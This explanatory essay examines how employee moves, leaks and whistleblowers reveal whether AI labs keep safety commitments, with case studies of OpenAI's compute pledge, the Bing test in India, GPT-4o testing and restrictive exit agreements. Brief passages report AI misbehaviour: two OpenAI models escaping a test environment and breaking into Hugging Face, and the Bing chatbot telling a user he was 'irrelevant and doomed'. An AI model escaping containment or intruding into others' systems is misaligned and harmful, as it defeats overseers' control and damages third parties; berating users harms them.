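# Employee moves, leaks and whistleblowers as a check on AI labs' safety commitments

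## What rival labs need to know about each other, and how they learn it without inspectors

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable AI systems. They also make safety commitments, which are promises, made alone or together, about how they will build these systems. A lab might promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or to stop training if the model crosses some threshold. Outsiders have few ways to check whether a lab keeps its commitments, so they depend heavily on what its employees reveal when they join a competitor, talk to reporters or file a complaint.

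Suppose two labs each have a large training run under way (the long computation, on thousands of chips, that produces a model) and agree to pause it until better safety tests exist. The first lab halts, but the second renames the project, moves it to another data centre and carries on. Six months later, the second lab has the stronger model, the first has lost half a year, and the danger that led to the pause is no smaller. Because each lab can foresee the other doing this, either may refuse to sign, even if its leaders think the other is probably honest. Breaking a safety commitment while appearing to keep it is a secret breach (game theorists call it secret defection), and fear of one can prevent an agreement that both sides want.

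In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories accepted that competitive pressure keeps any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month earlier, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that continues while the others stop could take the lead. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

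Verification means checking whether a party is keeping a commitment, using evidence other than its word. Formal verification uses agreed checks with rights of access, such as audits, inspections or monitoring devices. Informal verification means learning of breaches from people who move, leak or blow the whistle, without any agreed right of access. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want any method to give early and reliable warnings, meaning that it would very probably expose a violation before the violator gained a meaningful advantage. The time to exposure measures how early a warning comes, counting from the start of a secret breach until outsiders discover it.

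Favaro and Clark say a formal system for a pause still has to be built. In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, but the loosest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust rules might also prevent a pause, even a verified one. Until someone solves these problems, a lab that wants to know what its rival is doing has to rely largely on what people tell it.

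A lab needs to know only whether a rival has a large training run going on, roughly how large it is and when it started. The rival's method can stay secret. The lab also needs to be able to infer something from silence, so the rival's record of leaks matters even when nothing leaks. As an invented example, suppose the lab puts the chance of a breach at 20%, and insiders would expose a breach within six months half the time. After six quiet months, the chance has fallen only to 11%. If insiders would expose a breach nine times in ten, it falls to about 2%.

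### Moves, leaks and whistleblowing

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows the fact in question. Four legal terms affect how freely insiders can talk. A confidentiality clause forbids them to disclose the employer's non-public information, usually even after they leave. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even if it is based on public facts. A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves from working for a rival for a set period. A confidentiality clause would probably cover even the existence of a forbidden training run, and the run's technical details could well be trade secrets.

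A leak is an unauthorised disclosure to the press, a rival or the public. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger internally, to an authority or in public. Some leaks are also whistleblowing, and the distinction matters mainly because the law protects some whistleblowers but hardly any leakers.

| Channel | Who speaks | To whom | Legal risk | Usual detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
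| Move between labs | A researcher who has changed employer | New colleagues, in private | A suit over trade secrets or confidentiality, which can also reach the new employer; a non-compete clause can delay the move | Technical and first-hand, but only up to the day of leaving |
| Leak | An insider, usually anonymous | A reporter, a rival or the public | Dismissal or a suit for breach of confidentiality | Often one claim or one document, with nobody for rivals to question |
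| Whistleblowing | An insider whose name the recipient often knows | A manager or the board, an authority, or the public | Retaliation; the law protects only some reports | Possibly full, with documents, when it goes to an authority; thinner in public |

Researchers move between labs all the time. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a tightly connected ecosystem in which companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. The most sought-after bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Such a researcher would be well placed to say whether their old lab was still training a large model. Labs try to limit these moves with very high pay and strict non-compete clauses, Nolan reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers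 to Anthropic* (2025). The new employer also has a reason not to ask many questions, since the answers could expose it to a lawsuit. Still, a new hire could mention over lunch that the old lab never stopped training, which would tell a worried rival most of what it wants to know and would be hard for outsiders to prove.

Leaks matter more than they did a few years ago because labs publish less. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that, after ChatGPT came out, the top firms began asking employees to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing research papers. But researchers from rival labs continued to socialize. A press account excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* describes them living in the same San Francisco group houses and discussing papers there. This doesn't show that they leaked anything, but it means that an insider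 who wants to share something can easily find a listener.

Whistleblowing can fail to inform rival labs because an authority that receives a detailed report may investigate in confidence for months. It could end up penalising the lab that broke its commitment while the other lab, which is still pausing, hears nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programmes in which staff meet outside verifiers regularly and in person. Such a programme, with access that the lab has agreed to, is formal verification, and informal verification has to work without it.

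### The argument in five premises

The claim that labs need not fear secret breaches, because such secrets do not keep, depends on five premises:

1. Enough people know of the breach.
2. At least one of them tells.
3. The news reaches rivals in time to matter.
4. The rivals believe it.
5. Exposure costs the breaker more than the breach gained.

People who say that AI labs cannot keep secrets are mostly talking about the first two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with essentially no background checks or internal barriers, and that they chatted at San Francisco parties. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on models from 2023 and 2024, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529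 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who might notice a forbidden run, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

But Aschenbrenner was worried about Chinese espionage, and he thought that labs could fix the problem. By his estimate, only dozens of people need the key details of a given breakthrough, and a lab could vet them, monitor them closely and separate them from colleagues, a practice called compartmentalisation. He allows that more people would know the basic idea. That is all a rival needs to check on a pause, so the pool of possible informants is larger than his figure suggests. However, some of those people may not recognise a breach. An engineer who keeps the chips running may know about a training run but believe that the agreement permits it.

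The pool of potential whistleblowers may also be shrinking. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Favaro and Clark. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could run a very large AI project without hundreds of employees knowing, because a small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could erase these workers' memories and watch their every step. The post still describes a secret project of this kind as somewhat unlikely, partly because its computing and energy needs would be hard to hide.

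Even when many people know a secret, it doesn't follow that one of them will reveal it. The AI company Conjecture built its internal secrecy policy on the idea that "trust does not scale": if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all 30 keep it is 21%. But the 95% is an assumption, and Aschenbrenner offers a counterexample. Many employees of quantitative trading firms could wreck their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet those firms mostly keep their secrets. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI researcher who thinks that a breach of a safety commitment endangers the public has a moral reason to talk, which a trader lacks. The researcher's salary, company shares and contract are reasons to stay quiet.

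Even ordinary secrecy lasts for months. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, guessed in 2025 that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Favaro and Clark estimate that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. If a lab that broke its commitment kept up that pace while its rival stood still, a breach hidden for six months would leave it with a model able to handle tasks nearly three times as long. News can also reach the wrong people. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

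Whistleblowers' claims are hard to make credible because AI companies and their staff have already made so many excited claims. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicts that the public would dismiss an employee who announced that a model was massively speeding up research. A commenter on the post thought a whistleblower would need logs, model outputs or a lot of internal correspondence. Another suggested that a lab could plant false alarms so that nobody would believe a true one. Rival labs can judge such claims better than the public can, but they are not neutral. A lab that wants to end its pause has a strong incentive to use a poorly supported rumour as an excuse to resume, so false reports could destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping.

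If a lab is certain to be exposed for breaking a commitment, the penalty only has to exceed the gain to deter it. If the chance of exposure is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. The gain might be the lead in the whole industry, while the penalty might be some bad press and the end of a pause the lab was already ignoring. Kokotajlo also sees a political complication, since he expects the leaders of a secret project to bring in the White House early, so that the president would see a later whistleblower as a traitor.

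### Societal verification

Arms-control thinkers faced a version of this problem decades ago. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023) traces the idea of citizens as treaty monitors to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Joseph Rotblat, who like Szilard had worked on the Manhattan Project, later named it "societal verification". His *Societal Verification* (1993) proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make it every citizen's legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. He also wanted scientists to keep a register of colleagues and note changes of workplace or a sudden lack of publications, because a secret bomb project would need specialists. In a 1958 poll across six countries that he cites, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would report violations, against 69% of other people, though answering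 a poll carries none of the risk of reporting. Rotblat meant all this to supplement technical inspection, and he wanted the authority to ignore anonymous reports because a violator might flood it with hoaxes. Negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty later considered a "Rotblat clause" but did not agree on one. AI insiders are in a weaker position than the citizens Rotblat had in mind, because no treaty makes reporting a duty, their contracts often forbid it, and many of them speak only anonymously.

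### What to ask of each case

Real cases can test the five premises, with one limitation. A secret that never came out cannot be among them, so they reveal more about how exposure happens than about how often it fails to happen. The time to exposure also has to run from the start of the breach, which is often earlier than the first complaint inside the lab. With that in mind, the questions are:

- What did the lab hide, and what had it promised?
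- How many people knew?
- How long did outsiders remain in the dark?
- Who revealed it, and through which channel?
- How exact was the report, and could a rival have acted on it?
- What followed, for the lab and for the person who spoke?

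## OpenAI safety promises that insiders reported broken, 2022 to 2024

Between May and July 2024, current and former staff accused OpenAI of falling short of three safety commitments. They said the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI, then refused the researchers' requests for chips. They said Microsoft, its main partner, had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety board approved it. They also said OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week.

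In each case, a lab made a commitment that outsiders could not check, and staff reported that the lab had broken it. This is how informal verification is supposed to work. None of these commitments was to pause, though, and rival labs had made a similar promise only about testing.

### The 20% compute pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike added on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI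 Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later both leaders had resigned. Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he did not mention the 20% or accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

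That accusation came four days later in Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), which cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's share never came close to 20%. The leadership also routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" compute between budgets. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for their company shares, which the exit agreements of the time put at risk if they criticised OpenAI.

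The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

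It is surprisingly hard to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, and that the team could not tell which of several schedules the company had in mind:

- A fifth of the July 2023 compute in each of the four years. The team should have had that much from the start.
- Five per cent a year, adding up to 20%. The team should have received a little over 4% by the time Leike left.
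- One or two per cent a year for three years, with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI owed the team hardly anything yet.

Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. That is a breach under the first schedule, but a team that had received 4% would have been on track under the second. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received.

The wording also didn't make clear which teams should get the compute. The announcement's opening lines tie the 20% to the new team. Further down, OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected "many teams" to contribute. So the company could have counted alignment work done by other teams. It also never published how much compute it had "secured to date", a phrase that might cover chips it had ordered but not yet received. And because the 20% was based on the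 compute secured by July 2023, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more. If the total hypothetically doubled every year, the promised amount would be 1.25% of it after four years.

OpenAI does not seem to have used any of these defences at the time. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes do not address the 20%.

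The best argument for calling this a breach, whatever the arithmetic, is that the team asked for much less compute than the headline figure and its managers still refused. If they had been planning to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, they would presumably have told the people who were supposed to use it. Instead, they closed the team with more than three years to go.

### The Bing test in India

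The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI that reviewed new models for serious risks. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021 and were well ahead of any outside requirement. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Because they made this promise to each other, the public had little reason to watch whether they kept it.

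Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in February 2023 that by November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, Microsoft was publicly testing a search chatbot known as "Sidney" or "Sydney". According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told a user in India named Gupta, "You are irrelevant and doomed", and claimed that nobody would listen to a complaint. Hardly anyone outside India noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing worldwide and the chatbot unnerved a New York Times columnist. Reporters then looked for earlier traces of it and found them. Microsoft replied that the Indian tests had used "earlier models", according to Semafor, which criticised the company for not having disclosed them.

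So within about three months outsiders knew that the test had happened. They did not know that anyone had skipped a safety review.

In June 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo said in a New York Times report, which the NZ Herald also ran, that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval before the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Kokotajlo had heard about the missing approval from colleagues. The report said only that "some OpenAI employees believed" the Indian chatbot contained GPT-4.

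Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied Kokotajlo's claim, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. If the board's processes date from 2021, it isn't obvious why a predecessor was still reviewing products in 2023. OpenAI's spokeswoman said only that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day as the report, Casey Newton noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the report and that Microsoft denied it. Newton thought confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin.

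Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board. The same winter, Altman told the board that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, adds that a director heard about the Indian test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Both accounts probably come from Hagey, so they shouldn't count as independent.

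In May 2026, a witness named Campbell testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the deployment in India had come before the safety board's review, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The same article lists the deployment among the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023.

On this evidence, Microsoft rather than OpenAI skipped the review. OpenAI's failing was that its chief executive kept the matter from the board responsible for overseeing him.

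### Testing GPT-4o in a week

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. OpenAI's included rigorous safety testing of new models. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a promise among rivals, although the companies made it to a government and had no agreed way to check on each other. OpenAI later added the Preparedness Framework, its own procedure for measuring whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was the first big opportunity to use it.

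Two months after the launch, the Washington Post reported that, according to three people familiar with the matter, members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a party for the new model before testing began. One of the three complained that OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

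Unusually, OpenAI confirmed much of this. A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said this was enough time, but that the schedule had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Fortune (2024) later reported that the evaluations took nine days, citing people familiar with the situation.

The representative also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. His team did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that there would be little time to study them. A spokeswoman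 said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff.

This case is harder to call a breach than the other two. OpenAI had promised to test the model, and it did. The reporting doesn't suggest that it had promised a minimum number of days, and even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. They complained that the company had set the launch date first and fitted the tests around it, which would have made a bad result very inconvenient. An auditor with full access to OpenAI's files would have found completed tests and would still have had to judge whether a week was enough.

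Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, had described this weakness a month before the story broke. In posts reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he called the framework well drafted but warned that the people applying it might get too little time and have nobody outside the company to turn to. He also wrote that the public had no good way to tell whether a lab was keeping its commitments.

### How long the breaches stayed hidden

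| Episode | When it began | When outsiders learned of it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% compute pledge | July 2023 if the team was short from the start; November 2023 if the later refusals made the breach | 17 May 2024 (Leike's posts) and 21 May 2024 (Kahn's report) | 6 to 10½ months |
| GPT-4 test in India | November 2022 at the latest | February 2023 for the test itself; June 2024 for the missing approval | About 3 months for the test; 18 to 19 months for the missing approval |
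| GPT-4o testing | Shortly before the launch on 13 May 2024 | July 2024 | About 2 months |

The Indian test had the most witnesses because members of the public were using the chatbot, but its missing approval took the longest to become known. Users could see that the chatbot was rude but had no way to tell which model it ran on or whether a committee had approved the test. A forbidden training run would be similarly hard to expose if most of the staff believed it was permitted.

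These episodes began at different points over about a year and a half, but the accusations all came out between mid-May and mid-July 2024, which suggests a shared cause. According to the New York Times report, the departures of Sutskever and Leike prompted other former employees to speak. In the same weeks, the exit agreements became public, and OpenAI said it would release former staff from the clauses that forbade criticism.

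A rival listening for leaks in April 2024 would have heard nothing about a review that had been skipped seventeen months earlier. If insiders at a lab tend to stay quiet and then speak out at around the same time, another month without leaks is only weak evidence that the lab is keeping its promises.

### What a rival could have done, and what OpenAI paid

Suppose a competitor had agreed to spend a fifth of its own compute on alignment for as long as OpenAI did the same. It would have learned from Leike's posts that OpenAI's safety researchers were short of chips. From Kahn's report, it would have learned that they had received well under 20%, but not how much, and on some readings of the promise OpenAI would still have been on schedule. The competitor could reasonably have become suspicious, but it could not have proved a violation to anyone who wanted to dispute it.

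Anthropic might have learned more in private from Leike, who joined it on 28 May 2024, eleven days after his posts (Fortune, 2024). He had run the team and presumably knew its real budget, though he probably still owed OpenAI confidentiality. There is no public sign that he passed anything on, and newspapers had reported the main story before he started there.

News of the Indian test came too late to help anyone, because by June 2024 products based on GPT-4 had been on the market for over a year and any head start from skipping the review was gone. A rival reading the report that day also had only a second-hand accusation and a categorical denial to go on. With GPT-4o, competitors could at least have run their own tests on the released model. But testing before release is meant to find dangers before the public is exposed to them, and by July the public had been using the model for two months.

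A breach of a pause would be easier to judge than any of these cases, because one well-placed insider might be able to confirm whether a large training run was under way. But delays as long as the ones in these cases would also hurt rivals more.

The most serious penalty came before the public knew about any of this. The directors fired Altman in November 2023, and the Indian test was one of their reasons. No newspaper or rival had the power to fire him, but even the board's decision was reversed within days. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back, partly because their shares were worth so much, according to Newton. He returned, and most of the old board left.

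The public reports of 2024 had milder effects. OpenAI lost Leike to a direct competitor, and Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months. OpenAI also promised to allow more time for future testing. A White House spokeswoman said in response to the GPT-4o story that President Biden "expects" companies to meet their commitments. When Fortune (2024) asked in August about departing safety researchers, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated almost word for word the statement the company had given the New York Times in June.

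The reports of broken safety promises do not seem to have put investors off much. Newton put OpenAI's value at $90 billion less than a year after ChatGPT's release. By May 2026 it was $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The judge had just dismissed Musk's claims, but his suit was about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the safety complaints were true. OpenAI's value might have grown faster with a better reputation, but these figures give little support to the idea that exposure was a strong deterrent.

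### What became of the team and of such pledges

OpenAI told the roughly 25 people on its Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team, and moved them to other groups. According to Holmes, a reporter at The Information, the company described the change as integrating safety researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate. Holmes thought the new structure gave Altman more direct power. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving.

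The four-year compute pledge runs until July 2027, so on the most generous schedule OpenAI could still claim to be keeping it. Outsiders cannot tell whether other teams' alignment work has used the promised amount. When OpenAI (2025) described its safety arrangements before an international AI summit in Paris, it cited the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee, set up in May 2024, which oversees major releases. It is much harder for an insider to show that an oversight body met and was too lenient than to report that it never met. In 2026 OpenAI was still publishing a safety framework and test results, but it declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

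Some outsiders now track these promises systematically. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) concludes that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model, and lists OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex under the heading "Evading the rules". This monitoring doesn't require insiders, but it can detect only breaches that leave public evidence.

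Even when the facts are public, vague terms can make it hard to tell whether a lab has broken a safety commitment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development.

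## OpenAI's exit agreements and the demand for a right to warn

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI probably signed a contract that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the contract existed. When former employees said nothing about a broken safety commitment, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had no complaint or weren't allowed to make one. OpenAI has since dropped the ban on criticism, but its former employees still have a duty of confidentiality, which is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to report a secret breach.

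### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, and for many of them the equity was worth more than their salary. Equity "vests" in stages as an employee works, and people normally think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. OpenAI put it at risk in the following way:

1. On joining, an employee signed a confidentiality agreement and the paperwork for the equity. The paperwork said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release", which is a waiver of legal claims against the company, within 60 days or lose their vested equity. Few people seem to have given this line much thought.
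2. On leaving, they received a long set of exit documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When leavers asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI pushed back, and it warned one of them that not signing could affect their equity.
3. The release contained much more than a waiver. It banned disparaging remarks about OpenAI for life, told the leaver to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and made them liable for all damages if they broke either rule.
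4. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their equity. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat and told him that he would not be able to sell.

Being unable to sell equity could be nearly as bad as losing it. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could sell their equity only in tender offers, which were occasional sales that the company organised. Someone shut out of every tender offer would still own their equity, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had never taken anyone's away. The founding documents of the holding company for the equity, which Altman signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell. They also allowed it to cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

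Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who became head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, signed the agreement but later got legal advice that it probably wasn't enforceable. She said so in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that Adam Scholl co-wrote. Someone with seven days to decide was unlikely to get such advice in time.

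### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later made the accusation about the Indian test, received these documents when he resigned in April 2024. He estimated that the equity at stake was at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at about $1.7 to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. On those figures, refusing to sign would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

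Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI was worth more, and he told the company that he thought the policy was unethical. He wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say and that media attention scared him a bit. He had risked most of his savings only for the right to express opinions, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

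At least one other person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, refused to sign the exit documents that spring. OpenAI had dismissed him shortly before equity worth close to a million dollars was due to vest, and offered him the equity if he signed, according to thezvi.

### How the terms became public

On 11 May 2024 Kokotajlo wrote in a LessWrong comment that he had not signed the exit agreement and described what refusing had cost him. Six days later Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Piper had seen the agreement and described the lifelong ban, the secrecy clause and the threat to equity. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.

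Altman apologised the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. On 22 May Vox published documents that made it hard to believe the two men had learned of the provision so recently. Altman had signed the holding company's papers, though he may not have read every clause, and Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day threat.

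*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists more than 500 former employees who may have signed non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017. The number is rough, because the list of former staff was incomplete and several people on it said they had never signed. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, said his agreement did not threaten his equity because he had none. The ban on criticism stayed out of public view for about seven years, and the threat to equity for about five. Most current employees seem not to have known about either.

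This is evidence against the theory that secrets known to many people don't last. If each person has a 95% chance of staying quiet, Conjecture's formula puts the chance that 500 people all do so at less than one in 100 billion. But the formula treats each person's decision as independent, and all of these people had signed the same contract and most had money at stake. The secret also didn't endanger the public, so they had less moral reason to reveal it than someone who knew of a forbidden training run would.

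Leaders at Anthropic, a rival lab, probably knew about the terms too, and may well have known for years before the public did. Several of its founders had come from OpenAI, and Piper thought its leaders had likely signed non-disparagement agreements there. The first person to refuse the terms and say so publicly set off a chain of events that took less than two weeks. Other former employees gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents once a reporter asked for them.

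### What OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew

On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and would never take away vested equity, whether or not people had signed. It also said it would release former employees from existing clauses unless OpenAI had likewise agreed not to disparage them. The next day it sent messages releasing a majority of former employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

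Some of OpenAI's release emails said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Schlatter's email released him from the ban on criticism but didn't mention the secrecy clause, so he thought he might not be allowed to say the ban had existed. He asked for permission and got it. By the time *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release. But Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, apart from people with mutual agreements, such as Ilya Sutskever. People who had left earlier sometimes had to ask to be released.

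OpenAI kept control over share sales. Asked whether it would exclude critics, it told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that "we don't expect that to change". But CNBC reported, in a passage thezvi quotes, that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell only $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million.

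In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage and say that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. If that is right, another lab could use the same terms as long as nobody told a reporter.

Anthropic had used a milder version of these agreements. In July 2024, after LessWrong users raised the matter, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

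McCandlish also said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. This matters because companies usually offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off in return for extra pay, so someone who refuses loses the extra pay but keeps what they have already earned. But some of Anthropic's agreements had the same secrecy problem as OpenAI's. McCandlish regretted that they had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them, and a former employee replied that theirs had clearly prohibited it. Anthropic then released that person from the whole agreement.

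### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements allow them to voice concerns only to the companies that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much, they wrote, because these focus on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

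1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish it;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. let employees raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

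Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Former employees Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler gave their names. Two other former employees and all four current ones stayed anonymous. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current lab employee to sign by name. Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about and wanted to show that the problem went beyond OpenAI. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

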